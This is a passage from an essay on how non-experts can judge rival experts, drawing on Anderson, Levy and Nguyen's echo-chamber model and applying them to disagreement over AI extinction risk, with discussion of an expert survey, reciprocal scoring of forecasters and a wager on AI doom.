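Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, is more optimistic than Goldman. She argues that anyone with a high-school education and access to the web can decide which scientists to believe by checking four things:

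- **Expertise.** She ranks people on eight levels. At the bottom are laypeople, then people with a science degree or a distant professional degree, then scientists from other fields. Above them are outside scientists with a relevant skill, such as a statistician who checks a study's statistics. Next come people with doctorates in the field, then active researchers, then researchers whose work other experts use, and finally the field's leaders and prizewinners. The last three levels deserve much more weight than the others.
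- **Honesty.** Warning signs include conflicts of interest, past fraud, selective use of data and misrepresentation of opponents.
- **Epistemic responsibility.** Experts should answer to other researchers. They fail if they avoid peer review, repeat a claim after others have refuted it without responding, promote crackpot theories on other subjects, or choose to associate with crackpots.
- **Consensus.** A novice can consult reviews of the literature, surveys of experts and statements by scientific bodies. Before there is a consensus, Anderson says, she should suspend judgement.

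Anderson tests these criteria on climate change, using little more than a web search and Wikipedia. One review of published papers found that 75% endorsed or assumed human-caused warming, 25% took no position and none rejected it. In a survey, 97% of climatologists actively publishing on climate change agreed that people contribute significantly to it. Thirty-two national science academies endorsed the theory.

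The other side had a petition with more than 31,000 signatures, but fewer than 3,700 signers claimed degrees in atmospheric, environmental or earth sciences. *Scientific American* contacted 30 who claimed doctorates in climate science and found one active researcher. A report that circulated with the petition imitated the layout of a leading scientific journal and had a fake volume number.

Several of these steps work only if climate science is already a reliable field. Doctorates, peer review, citations, prizes and consensus all reflect the judgments of a field's own members. If astrologers set up university departments, reviewed one another's papers and gave one another prizes, nearly all the active researchers would agree that the planets shape personality, and skeptics would struggle to publish. Anderson's criteria would then favor the astrologers over a physicist who doubted astrology.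 Her rule about crackpot theories would count against an astrologer only if he also promoted some other notorious belief.

Climate science is different because outsiders can compare its old projections with measured temperatures, as Hausfather and colleagues did. Anderson's novice doesn't use that record, but the record is the evidence that climate scientists' rankings of one another are informative.

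Other steps work without any such assumption. A novice can see that a report has a fake volume number without trusting climatology. She can also follow Anderson's example without knowing biology. In it, someone says that no fossils link one species to another. A paleontologist answers with a series of fossils between land mammals and modern whales, in which the hind limbs gradually shrink and the nostrils move to the top of the head. The skeptic repeats that there are no such fossils. A novice can see that this doesn't answer the paleontologist, whereas saying that two of the animals were reptiles would have been an answer, though a wrong one.

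Anderson's criteria mostly don't produce a verdict on AI catastrophe. Hinton and LeCun are both at the top of the hierarchy of expertise, and people disagree about which field's hierarchy to use. The AI Impacts survey found no consensus, so the novice should suspend judgement, though being unable to choose between 1% and 25% is not the same as concluding that the risk is zero.

### Whether novices can apply the criteria

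Even where a field is reliable, many novices would struggle to apply Anderson's criteria. In 2015 Ghana's Food and Drugs Authority approved trials of an Ebola vaccine, and the Ghana Academy of Arts and Sciences objected that the country wasn't ready. Both bodies had real experts, but each spoke as an institution, so it was hard for listeners to rank the scientists behind the statements. Most Ghanaians got their information from radio and television rather than the web, and a rumor spread that the trials would bring Ebola to the country. Parliament suspended the trials and approved them five months later, but they never took place. A diligent citizen with a high-school education would have had trouble even finding the information that Anderson's criteria require.

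People also apply the criteria unevenly, depending on the expert's conclusion. Anderson describes experiments by Dan Kahan and colleagues, who showed people photographs and strong academic credentials of supposed climate scientists. Among people who favored equality and community, 89% agreed that a scientist who called global warming a high risk was a trustworthy expert, and 51% agreed when the same scientist, with the same credentials, called it a low risk. Among people who favored hierarchy and individualism, the figures were 23% and 86%.

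The philosopher Johnny Brennan suggested in 2020 that novices should examine how they judge experts as well as the experts themselves. Levy describes this as a heavily qualified version of Anderson's hope. This self-examination could help with the bias Kahan found. A novice could ask whether she would still respect Hinton's Nobel Prize if he said AI was safe, or LeCun's career if he said it was deadly. If not, she wasn't relying on credentials. She becomes fairer to both men by asking, but she learns nothing new about either.

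Brennan also gives an example of how hard the criteria can be to apply. The physicist William Happer denies that people are causing climate change, and Brennan considers him an outsider to climate science, but a novice would have trouble knowing that. Levy adds that the field draws on physics, so being a physicist doesn't settle whether Happer is an outsider.

Levy concludes that philosophers should stop trying to solve the novice/expert problem. He accepts that people use criteria like Goldman's and Anderson's and that the criteria are sensible, but he thinks people can use them only to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts universities will trust the professors they appoint, and someone who trusts a dissident institute will trust the experts it promotes. Both are checking credentials, but neither can use the criteria to show that she started in the right place, because that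 would take expertise.

Levy's best example is independence. Scientists constantly rely on one another, and a biologist who accepted nothing on trust would get little done. The point at which healthy dependence becomes groupthink may differ between glaciologists and computational linguists. Critics of climate science say that its consensus is groupthink. To judge this accusation, a novice has to know how much deference is normal in that field. Levy compares a novice who tries to judge it to a scientist who gives confident verdicts outside his own specialty, which philosophers call epistemic trespassing.

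This argument is persuasive about independence, and about interests when both sides have them. It is less persuasive about the cruder checks, because a novice who notices a fake volume number isn't trespassing on anyone's specialty. Levy could reply that the novice is trusting whoever told her about the fake number. That's true, but she can check the track record of ordinary factual reporting, and she doesn't need to start by trusting either side's scientists.

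Levy also says that if a criterion could settle a dispute, people would usually have used it already. This explains why lasting disputes are the ones the criteria fail to settle. But it doesn't show that the criteria are useless to someone who has only just heard of a dispute, and Levy agrees that reminders to check credentials and funding sometimes help.

His own advice is to "trust well", and to reform institutions so that reliable sources become more prominent. For climate change, people can start with scientific bodies that deserve their trust and extend it from there. For AI catastrophe, it's much less clear where to start, because no institution has shown that it can forecast such an event.

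### Whether honest experts tend to be right

These examples suggest that without a track record, lay tests can expose bad faith and carelessness but mostly can't rank competence. A novice can still recognize some incompetence. If an expert says that extinction is more likely by 2050 than by 2100, he is mistaken, because anything that happens by 2050 has also happened by 2100. The novice can also test whether an expert knows the debate by asking him to state his opponents' argument in a way that they accept. Passing that test would show that he is an expert in Goldman's weak sense, but so are many people on both sides of the AI debate.

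Defenders of Goldman and Anderson can reasonably reply that honest experts who answer their critics may tend to be more accurate in fields where people can check their accuracy. If so, honesty and responsiveness should be some evidence of accuracy in fields where people can't check it.

Suppose that in fields with track records, 70% of reliable experts answer their critics properly, compared with 50% of unreliable ones. Seeing an expert answer critics properly would then multiply the odds that he is reliable by 1.4, and seeing him fail to do so would multiply them by 0.6. A novice could apply those figures to experts on a cognitive island, where he cannot check their success.

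These tests might work, but only if the island has some reliable experts. An astrologer can be honest and patiently answer every objection, yet still be unable to read personality from the planets. Likewise, if nobody can forecast whether AI will cause extinction, the odds that a given forecaster is reliable start at zero, and passing the tests can't raise them.

The figures also don't help a novice choose between two experts who both behave well. Kokotajlo and Lifland published an unflattering grade of their own scenario, and Christiano moved a claim to a footnote after a reader objected that it was too strong. On the more skeptical side, Summerfield and colleagues praised the controls in one of Anthropic's studies and admitted a weakness in their own comparison with apes. If all of them get a factor of 1.4, the factors cancel out, although the novice has some reason to give less weight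 to people on either side who won't engage.

The reply also needs evidence that nobody seems to have collected. Researchers could take old scientific disputes that outsiders couldn't judge at the time but that events have since settled. They could have novices rate each expert's honesty and responsiveness using only what the experts wrote then, and check whether the higher-rated experts proved right. They would have to choose the disputes by a fixed rule, because famous ones tend to be those in which the experts who behaved badly were also wrong. They would also need to include long-range forecasts, since an expert who answers critics well about next year's results may have no idea about the next century.

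Anderson's climate case would be one success, because the scientists who corrected their errors were also the ones whom later temperatures supported, but a single success is weak evidence. And if the signs did predict accuracy, people who want to seem trustworthy would learn to imitate them, as coached witnesses already imitate confidence.

### What is left of each test

| Test | What the novice sees | What she infers | What justifies the inference | What is left on an island |
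|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments | One expert answers objections and the other doesn't | The first knows more and is more likely to be right | Good arguers also get good results | She can discount people who only repeat themselves |
| Numbers | Most experts take one side | That side is probably right | Each expert is better than chance and would sometimes catch the others' mistakes | She can learn what experts think and whether they agree |
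| Credentials | Degrees, posts and prizes | The holder is competent | The chain of examiners starts with people whose success was visible | She can rely on experts from tested fields for parts of a claim |
| Interests | Who pays an expert, and what he risks by speaking | How likely he would be to say the same thing if it were false | Comparison with experts who have no stake | She can discount paid opinions and recognize sincerity, but not accuracy |
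| Honesty and responsibility | Fake documents, misquotation, or corrections after criticism | The expert's claims do or don't reflect the evidence | Honest, responsive experts are more accurate where people can check | She can reject frauds, but can't choose between honest rivals |

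## How novices who rely on their own judgement can entrench their errors

A novice who can't choose between honest, well-qualified rivals might read the arguments about AI catastrophe herself and trust whichever expert makes the most sense to her. She is then judging the experts by the opinions she has formed. On a cognitive island, where only experts can recognize expertise, her choice will be about as good as her grasp of the subject. If she has misunderstood something important, the experts she picks will probably share the misunderstanding.

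### Whether anyone on an island can use an expert

Michael Cholbi argued in 2007 that nobody can make use of moral experts, whom he defines as people who very reliably give correct moral advice. He accepts that such people may exist and may recognize one another. But a person without moral expertise can't tell correct advice from incorrect advice, so she can't identify an expert. Asking an adviser for his reasons doesn't help, because telling good moral reasons from bad ones takes the same expertise. Anyone who can recognize a moral expert already has that expertise and doesn't need the advice.

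Nguyen notices a gap in this argument. Cholbi shows at most that novices can't see moral success directly, and novices can't see success in particle physics either. They can still trust physicists because working reactors depend on physics. Cholbi also needs the premise that no visible success depends on morality in this way. Once Nguyen adds it, the argument applies to every cognitive island and implies that experts are useless on all of them. Nguyen thinks this is plainly false of music. He has plenty of musical training and still constantly asks other trained musicians which albums to buy or who the best voice teacher in town is.

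In his view, Cholbi goes wrong by treating everyone as either a complete novice or an expert who needs no help. Most people who ask for advice are partial experts. Nguyen gives several examples, including these two:

- **The faster friend.** You and Samantha almost always agree about moral questions once you have both thought them through, but she needs moments where you need a month. A student has plagiarized and says he misunderstood the rules, and you have to decide at once whether to report him to the dean. Samantha would give him another chance, so you do.
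- **The blind spot.** You have good moral judgement in general, but your jokes about race keep hurting people. Your friend Jed has proved sensible on every question where you can judge him. He says your Day of the Dead costume is insensitive. You can't see why, but you trust him and go as Thor.

The second example depends on moral skill carrying over from one kind of question to another. Nguyen can assume this because he claims only that morality as a whole is cut off from other subjects, not that its parts are cut off from each other. The assumption is riskier for AI, since an adviser who understands today's systems may be a poor judge of much more powerful ones.

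People also learn from what their friends don't say. Nguyen borrows an example from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg, who points out that you know no meteor hit a major city yesterday because somebody would have told you. Similarly, if you have morally perceptive friends and none of them has criticized you lately, that is some evidence that you have behaved decently. But friends who share your faults would also say nothing.

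Cholbi's argument still applies to complete novices. Nguyen observes that hardly anyone claims to be a complete novice about morality, but plenty of people know nothing about music or macroeconomics. Many people know just as little about AI risk. If they read about it, they can escape Cholbi's problem, but only by becoming partial experts, who have a different problem.

### How to recognize someone better than yourself

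Partial experts judge advisers partly by whether the advisers agree with them, which creates what Nguyen calls the agreement problem. If you already have an opinion on a question, an adviser who agrees adds nothing, since you rated him an expert for sharing your opinions. An adviser who disagrees is wrong by your standards, so you trust him less. You could therefore use this method to find people as good as yourself, but not better.

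Nguyen answers that how two people came to agree can matter as much as the agreement itself. In his challenger case, your academic advisor, Scott, keeps attacking your considered opinions with new arguments. After thinking them over, you usually decide they are better than your own and change your mind. You end up agreeing, but the better arguments keep coming from Scott, which gives you reason to think he is the greater expert. In the explainer case, you have strong moral intuitions that you can't put into words, and you worry that they are incoherent. Judith shares them and explains them far better than you can, which gives you reason to think she understands the subject more deeply.

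These cases solve the agreement problem as Nguyen states it, because you can come to rate Scott and Judith above yourself. But you still decide whether Scott's arguments are better and whether Judith's explanations seem true. Nguyen's example of how this goes wrong is a selfish person who reads Ayn Rand and finds his views put with convincing clarity. Rand passes his explainer test as easily as Judith passes yours, and he comes to treat her books as scripture.

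### Why opponents can't agree on a licence

Cholbi asks whether one person can find an expert for herself, while the philosopher Sarah McGrath asks whether people who disagree can find a method they all accept. Nguyen calls a generally accepted method of identifying and ranking experts a public licence. Two people who dispute what a distant sign says can both have their eyes tested, but McGrath says there is "no analogue to an eye exam" for moral judgement.

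Nguyen thinks this problem can't be solved on a cognitive island. Ranking the experts takes judgement in the subject the parties disagree about, so people with different views will rank them differently. Libertarians and progressives, for example, may agree about who is an economist but each trust the economists on their own side. A like-minded group can license experts for its own use, but its opponents have no reason to respect the licence. The parties could also accept a procedure that merely ends the argument, such as a court ruling, but the losers would have no reason to think the court had found the truth.

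According to Prindle Institute's *What Should You Do in the Face of Moral Disagreement?*, McGrath assumes that people should give the opinions of their epistemic peers, those they have reason to think equally smart and well informed, as much weight as their own. She also assumes that they should treat everyone as a peer on moral questions, because they have no independent way to find out who judges better. Ben Sherman objects in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* that people who favor marriage equality and gender equality can already reject this view on those issues. Even if he is right, their opponents won't accept their reasons, so there is still no public licence.

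A novice who gives everyone equal weight still needs a licence, because somebody has to decide whom to include. Averaging Hinton's 10% with Jensen Huang's zero gives a 5% chance of extinction, ignoring their different deadlines. Adding Roman Yampolskiy, who has put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, raises the average to about 36%.

### Runaway echo chambers

Nguyen combines these difficulties into what he calls a runaway personal echo chamber. A person is at risk of one when three things are true:

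1. She relies on other experts to check and reinforce her own beliefs and abilities.
2. She uses those same beliefs and abilities to decide who the experts are.
3. Nothing that works independently of her own abilities in the subject can show that she or her experts have failed.

Almost everybody relies on others in this way and so meets the first condition. The other two hold on any cognitive island. A novice whose judgement is mostly sound will choose good advisers who improve it, but one whose judgement is badly wrong will choose bad advisers who make it worse. Nguyen's example is a man who admires pick-up artists and takes them as his moral guides. They encourage him to lie to and manipulate women, and their approval makes him more confident that he is doing nothing wrong.

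*The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2018) suggests that people use agreement to judge advisers when nobody tells them who is right. In its experiment, 46 volunteers briefly saw two boxes of dots and said which contained more. The task was hard enough that each person was right about 71% of the time. After answering, each volunteer heard a recorded adviser and could change the answer. Half the volunteers were told when their final answer was wrong. The other half got no feedback but still valued the more accurate advisers more highly. Pescetelli and Yeung think they did this by noticing which advisers agreed with them when they felt sure.

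That worked because the advisers' mistakes were unrelated to the volunteers'. In later experiments the two sets of mistakes were correlated, and people without feedback misjudged the advisers in predictable ways. Someone who judges advisers by whether they agree with her will overrate those who share her errors.

The arithmetic also shows why sound judgement matters so much at the start. Suppose a person answers yes/no questions correctly with probability a, and an adviser does so with probability b. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that they agree on a question is

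ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

since they agree when both are right or both are wrong. The table gives the results for two people, one who is usually right and one who is usually wrong.

| Adviser is right | Agrees with someone right 70% of the time | Agrees with someone right 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 66% | 34% |
| 60% of the time | 54% | 46% |
| 30% of the time | 42% | 58% |

Someone who is right more than half the time will find that the best adviser agrees with her most often, while someone who is right less than half the time will find that the worst adviser does. Someone right exactly half the time will agree with every adviser equally often and so learn nothing about any of them.

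Listening to the chosen adviser widens the gap. When the first person and her best adviser agree, they are right 95% of the time, but when the second person and her worst adviser agree, they are right only 16% of the time, about half as often as she was on her own. If the second person treats the agreement as confirmation, she becomes more confident on the questions where she is most likely to be wrong.

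A novice who is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions can still be misled if she judges advisers by how often they agree with her. An adviser who makes all the same mistakes agrees with her every time, although he is also right only 70% of the time. An adviser who is right 90% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent of hers, agrees with her on only 66% of questions, so he looks much worse.

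### Why it takes no vice

The novices in these examples need not be lazy or dishonest. It is sensible to ask for advice, to prefer advisers who seem to get things right, and to become surer when they agree. Nguyen compares this with a bias described by the philosopher Thomas Kelly, in which people look harder for flaws in opinions they dislike. Someone who knows about that bias can correct it by scrutinizing her own opinions just as hard. But if her judgement is unsound, equal scrutiny will not show her which side is right.

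Other philosophers have defended people in echo chambers more broadly. Levy argues in *Echoes of covid misinformation* that people inside an echo chamber are rational to adjust their beliefs to what they hear there. *From Belief Polarization to Echo Chambers* suggests that building an echo chamber may sometimes be a person's best defense against systematic misinformation. A novice who ignores people she has good reason to think dishonest does the same on a small scale.

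A reasonable-looking rule for trusting other people's evidence can even turn an opponent's honest report into a reason against it. In the model described in *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018), agents doubt reported evidence more when it comes from someone whose beliefs differ more from their own. Suppose that an agent thought a result was 75% likely before hearing any report of it. Her confidence that it really happened becomes

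1 − d × m × (1 − 0.75)

where d is the distance between her beliefs and the reporter's, and m sets how quickly distrust grows with distance. If m is 2, she fully believes a reporter who shares her beliefs (d = 0). A reporter at a distance of 0.5 leaves her at 75%, so his report has no effect. One at a distance of 0.9 leaves her at 55%, so she now thinks the result less likely than if he had said nothing.

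Nguyen concludes that runaway echo chambers are "inevitable and inescapable" on cognitive islands. This seems too strong for actual subjects, because he also says there may be no perfect islands. Even on a perfect island, a novice can catch an expert who contradicts himself, though a false view of the future can contain no contradictions.

### Echo chambers that somebody builds

The term "echo chamber" usually refers to something people build, often to gain power over others. Nguyen's *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2018) distinguishes echo chambers from epistemic bubbles. In an epistemic bubble, other opinions are missing, as when all your friends read the same newspaper. In an echo chamber, people have also learned to distrust outsiders. Showing someone what she has missed can burst a bubble, but it doesn't help much if she thinks the people who disagree with her are liars.

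Nguyen's main example comes from Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella's study of the audiences of Rush Limbaugh and Fox News. Limbaugh kept attacking the mainstream media, which left his followers dependent on him and a few approved sources. A leader can even make criticism work in his favor. Nguyen imagines a cult leader who tells his followers that alien ghosts control everyone else's minds, and that the people they control will call the group a cult. When outsiders do call it a cult, the leader's prediction comes true.

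The echo chambers that Jamieson and Cappella describe can form around climate change or medicine, where outsiders can check some of the claims. They therefore explain the chambers' survival by people's faults, such as leaders' distortions and followers' preference for comfort. A runaway echo chamber needs a cognitive island but no leader, and it can form around one person reading alone. The two kinds can reinforce each other, and Nguyen expects social media to speed up the runaway kind by making like-minded advisers easier to find.

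People on both sides of the AI debate have supplied reasons to dismiss opponents in advance. In his survey of skepticism about AI risk, Yampolskiy lists insults aimed at people who worry about it, including "crypto-religious" and "AI weenies". He also calls people who reject every concern "AI risk deniers", and quotes Upton Sinclair's remark that a man finds it hard to understand something if his salary depends on not understanding it. Many AI researchers do have a financial interest in AI, but a reader who thinks the remark settles the matter will expect them to disagree with her and will learn nothing when they do. The same is true of a reader who thinks the worried people belong to a religion.

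### What happens when people trust everyone

If novices entrench their errors by choosing advisers on their own judgement, one remedy is to let everyone influence them, not only the people they consider reliable. The philosopher Bert Baumgaertner tested this rule, which he called Impartiality, in a computer simulation published in 2014.

Nguyen finds the results disheartening. The rule spread true beliefs only when Baumgaertner assumed that confident agents were more likely to be right. Without that assumption, it spread whichever beliefs agents held most stubbornly. Nguyen calls the assumption "wildly implausible", and Kahneman's experience of assessing officer candidates shows that a person can be very confident in predictions that are close to worthless. In the argument about AI, the rule would presumably favor people who put the chance of catastrophe at zero or 99% over people who say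 they aren't sure.

Baumgaertner still hopes that some version of the rule will work. Alice Huang's simulated scientists did somewhat better when half of them chose their informants at random. But they also tossed the coin themselves in every round, and nobody can gather evidence about human extinction in a comparable way. Nguyen also worries that a person may be unable to set aside her own judgement so completely, and he thinks it would be a terrible sacrifice even if she could.

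### Two licences for judging AI risk

The dispute over AI catastrophe involves at least two rival standards for whom to trust. By one, novices should trust people who build AI systems, because they know how the systems work. By the other, they should trust people who have studied the arguments about AI safety, because the question is what future systems will do, not how to build today's.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, measured how much the two kinds of knowledge overlap. Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. About 10% responded, giving a sample of 111. Two-thirds were academics, about a sixth worked in industry, and about a tenth were safety researchers.

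Most of them didn't know two basic ideas in the safety literature. Instrumental convergence is the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as preserving themselves, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. For scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than people, the figure was 58%. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the detailed results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

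Even so, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. This doesn't mean that 77% thought a catastrophe was likely. In the same survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. The two figures add up to 120%, so at least 20% must have agreed with both statements. These views are consistent, since a danger can deserve attention even if some people exaggerate it.

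Yampolskiy states the second licence outright when he says that most experts on AI are not experts on AI safety, and that a person who knows everything about cement doesn't necessarily know where to put a building's emergency exits. He also criticizes commentators who haven't read the main books on AI risk. But his list of objections to AI safety includes the opposite complaint, that safety researchers don't write code. Field's results slightly support that complaint, because the safety researchers were slightly less familiar with technical machine learning concepts than the other respondents.

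Knowing the safety literature and building AI are both treated as qualifications for judging AI risk, and each favors the people who promote it. Someone who finds the safety literature unconvincing will probably stop reading it, so the people who know it best will tend to be those it convinced. Yampolskiy describes skeptics as people who reject the "scientific consensus of the AI Safety community". That consensus may be justified, but people who joined the community because they were worried were already likely to agree with it. A person who becomes convinced that AI will kill everyone may refuse to build it, as Coxon did when he left Anthropic, so the people still building it will tend to be less afraid.

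Nguyen's example of the same mistake is a person who believes in the Paleo diet and chooses advisers because they believe in it too. She shouldn't be impressed that they all recommend Paleo, even if each of them reached that opinion independently.

Agreeing on who counts as an expert would not settle the argument, whether the test is having built AI or knowing the safety literature. LeCun and Hinton have both built AI, and they disagree about the danger. Among people who know the safety literature, Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about how bad it is, and Barnett and colleagues have published a detailed critique of Yudkowsky and Soares.

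### How a first impression can choose the experts

Suppose two novices, Ann and Ben, each spend an evening reading about AI risk. Ann is struck by how little anyone can tell about an AI system's goals. Ben is struck by how much the catastrophe scenarios resemble science fiction. Neither reaction is foolish, and neither novice has yet decided whom to trust.

Ann then finds that safety researchers explain her worry better than she could and point out dangers she hadn't thought of. The researchers pass the tests that Scott and Judith passed. When she reads that 63% of AI experts barely know what instrumental convergence is, she concludes that most of them haven't studied the problem. Ben has the same experience with skeptical engineers. He concludes from the 63% that people who build AI for a living have never needed the idea. Each has now adopted one of the two licences, partly because of the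 same statistic.

Suppose Ann starts out 60% confident that AI poses a serious danger of catastrophe, and Ben starts out 40% confident. Each then finds five more advisers who share their view, and treats each adviser's agreement as multiplying the odds that the view is right by 1.5. Ann ends up 92% confident and Ben 8%, though neither has learned anything about AI that the other couldn't have learned.

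Much of this shift in confidence is a mistake that novices could avoid. If Ann remembers that she chose her advisers because they agreed with her, their agreement adds nothing, and she should still be 60% confident. But her advisers also give her new arguments, which she has to assess with the same judgement that led her to them. If that judgement is unsound, remembering how she chose them will not protect her from bad arguments. This qualifies Nguyen's claim that runaway echo chambers need no vice, because a very careful person would escape part of the effect, though perhaps not all of it.

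Ann and Ben's views on what AI can do will probably become less entrenched than their views on extinction, because results such as the 2025 Olympiad medals can prove their advisers wrong.

### What the survey can and can't support

Field found that respondents' opinions clustered, with some tending to see AI as a tool that people can switch off and others as an agent that people may lose control of. The first group was less familiar with the safety literature. Of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% thought that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

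Field takes this as a sign that some skepticism comes from not knowing the research. That may be right, but worried people also have more reason to read about safety, and working in the field could produce both knowledge and worry. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was also weak, at −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. With a sample this small, the true correlation could be anywhere from close to zero to about −0.4.

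People can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. About half of the respondents agreed that self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI systems, so at least one in seven of them accepted something close to instrumental convergence without knowing the term. And 43% of respondents were unfamiliar with empirical risk minimization, an idea from machine learning itself.

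There are also doubts about the sample. People interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond. Most of the safety researchers came from the same Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey, and the averages of their answers could all have come from a group of only seven people.

Nguyen's model predicts that first impressions lead people to particular experts, whose agreement then makes them more confident. Field did not measure this process. Field asked people what they believed and which terms they knew, but not whom they trusted, what they had thought at first or how their confidence had changed. Clusters of belief would appear if the model were correct, but they would also appear if one side had simply read more and was right.

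Field came closest to testing this by having respondents read one of four short passages. Three warned about technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a news article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Opinions hardly moved, and Field couldn't show that any passage had an effect. This is consistent with experts being entrenched, but only 87 people got past this part of the survey, about 22 per passage, which is too few to detect a modest change. They were also professionals, most of whom had presumably heard the argument before. To test the prediction about novices, researchers would have to randomly assign which side's argument each person reads first, let them choose their own reading after that, and ask them months later whom they trust and how sure they are.

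## What a novice can use in place of a track record

Where forecasters have no track record, researchers and bettors have looked for other ways to judge them. They have paid forecasters to predict one another's forecasts, bet money on whether the world will end, and asked opponents to agree on smaller questions whose answers would change their minds.

### Scoring forecasters against one another

Under reciprocal scoring, a forecaster earns money by guessing what other good forecasters will say. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues divide people with strong records into two teams that can't talk to each other. Each person's prize depends on how close her forecast comes to the other team's median, so the organizers can pay her without waiting for the event. Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* that if all the teams expect the others to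 strive for accuracy, the natural answer for them to settle on is the most accurate one.

People who are rewarded for giving matching answers could also settle on a lazy one. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie have to say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. They could all write zero without thinking, all write 100 million after a quick search, or all write 500 million after serious modeling. In each case, anyone who changed their answer alone would lose the prize. Karger and colleagues argue that the group will settle on the careful answer if everybody knows that at least one person always works hard, and if they all expect careful people to reach the same answer.

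The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament showed that careful people disagree about AI. A superforecaster who wanted a prize for matching the experts' median would have had to submit a 3% chance of extinction from AI without believing it.

Karger and colleagues first tried the method on questions whose answers became known. In June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online predicted ten quantities for the end of the month, including the price of oil and the temperature in Sydney. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups and offered five $100 prizes in each. In one group the prizes went to the people whose predictions were closest to the truth, in another to those closest to the predictions of a panel of superforecasters, and in the control group to people chosen at random.

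Predicting the panel worked about as well as predicting the truth. In units of the control group's standard deviation, where lower is better, the median score was −0.52 for people predicting the panel, −0.53 for people predicting the truth and −0.34 for the controls. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, people predicting the panel did slightly worse than those predicting the truth (−0.51 against −0.61) but still beat the controls.

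The superforecasters on the panel scored −0.87, so anyone who tried to match their answers was aiming close to the truth. The researchers knew the superforecasters were good because they had done well on earlier questions that resolved. No panel has a record like that on extinction, so a forecaster who tries to match a panel's answers about it may end up far from the truth.

In a second study, two teams of a dozen proven forecasters estimated in August 2020 how many Americans would die of Covid under each of 13 policies or policy combinations, such as a national mask mandate. The government never adopted most of these policies as described, so nobody can score those estimates. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020 and 0.85 for 2021. Karger and colleagues take this as a sign that the method gives stable answers.

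The forecasters also estimated how many people would die without any sudden change of policy, and those estimates could be checked against the actual deaths. Their median for 2020 was about 280,000, but just under 379,000 people died. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, but nearly 317,000 people had died that year by the end of September. A forecaster who had foreseen the 2021 deaths would presumably have earned less than one who predicted 110,000, because the prize depended on the other team's median rather than the actual deaths.

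The theory behind the method doesn't rule this out. Karger and colleagues model a forecaster who submits a forecast *f* and gets a payoff of

−α(f − θ)² − π(f − m)² − cost of effort

Here θ is the true answer, *m* is the average of everyone's forecasts, α is how much she cares about the truth, and π is the size of the prize for agreement. They assume that each person's information is right on average, so her own information is her best guess about both θ and *m*, and she does best by reporting it honestly. But if the available evidence misleads everyone in the same way, and careful study leads them all to 10% when the right figure is 0.1%, they will all submit 10% and collect the full prize. The same would happen if the evidence led them all to 0.1% and the right figure were 10%.

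A novice can still use reciprocal scores to see which experts understand the other side. Karger and colleagues mention a proposal to score forecasters on how well they predict the answers of rival schools of thought about China. An organizer could score AI experts the same way, as a measurable version of the test of whether someone can state an opponent's argument fairly. An expert who wrongly thinks his opponents all say 90%, or all say zero, would fail.

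### Bets paid in advance

An ordinary bet on the end of the world doesn't work, because someone who bets that the world will end can't collect if they win. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky avoided this problem by having Caplan, the optimist, pay $100 up front (Caplan 2017). If AI outside human control hasn't ended the world by January 1, 2030, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation. Under the terms of the bet, the world hasn't ended if biological humans are still on its surface.

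Doubling the money looks like even odds, but Yudkowsky has the use of the $100 for 13 years. If he can earn a return of *r* a year above inflation, it will grow to 100(1 + r)¹³ dollars. He expects to pay back 200(1 − p), where *p* is the probability that AI ends the world in time. The bet breaks even when these are equal, so

p = 1 − (1 + r)¹³ ÷ 2

| Return above inflation | Probability of doom at which the bet breaks even |
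|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5.5% | 0% |

At a 2% return, the bet favors Yudkowsky if the probability that AI kills everyone by 2030 is above 35%, and Caplan if it is below. Someone who put the probability at 10% should therefore have taken Caplan's side. Caplan's willingness to bet doesn't distinguish a person who finds the idea fanciful, as he does, from one who is very worried.

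Yudkowsky's side shows even less, because at a 5.5% return the bet is simply a loan. Caplan described it as mainly a bet that interest rates would stay below that level. In the comments, the economist Scott Sumner asked how it differed from any other loan, and another reader thought the main uncertainty was whether both men would remember to settle it. Someone paying 10% above inflation on a credit card should accept the $100 even if he thinks AI is harmless.

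Yudkowsky also commented that the bet didn't necessarily represent a strong opinion. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one of them against the AI program AlphaGo beating the Go champion Lee Sedol, while Caplan kept winning. He was at least partly joking that he wanted to use Caplan's winning streak to save the world. Caplan's perfect record doesn't help a novice much either, because, as one reader pointed out, a person could make ten safe bets against hyperinflation and then boast of having won them all.

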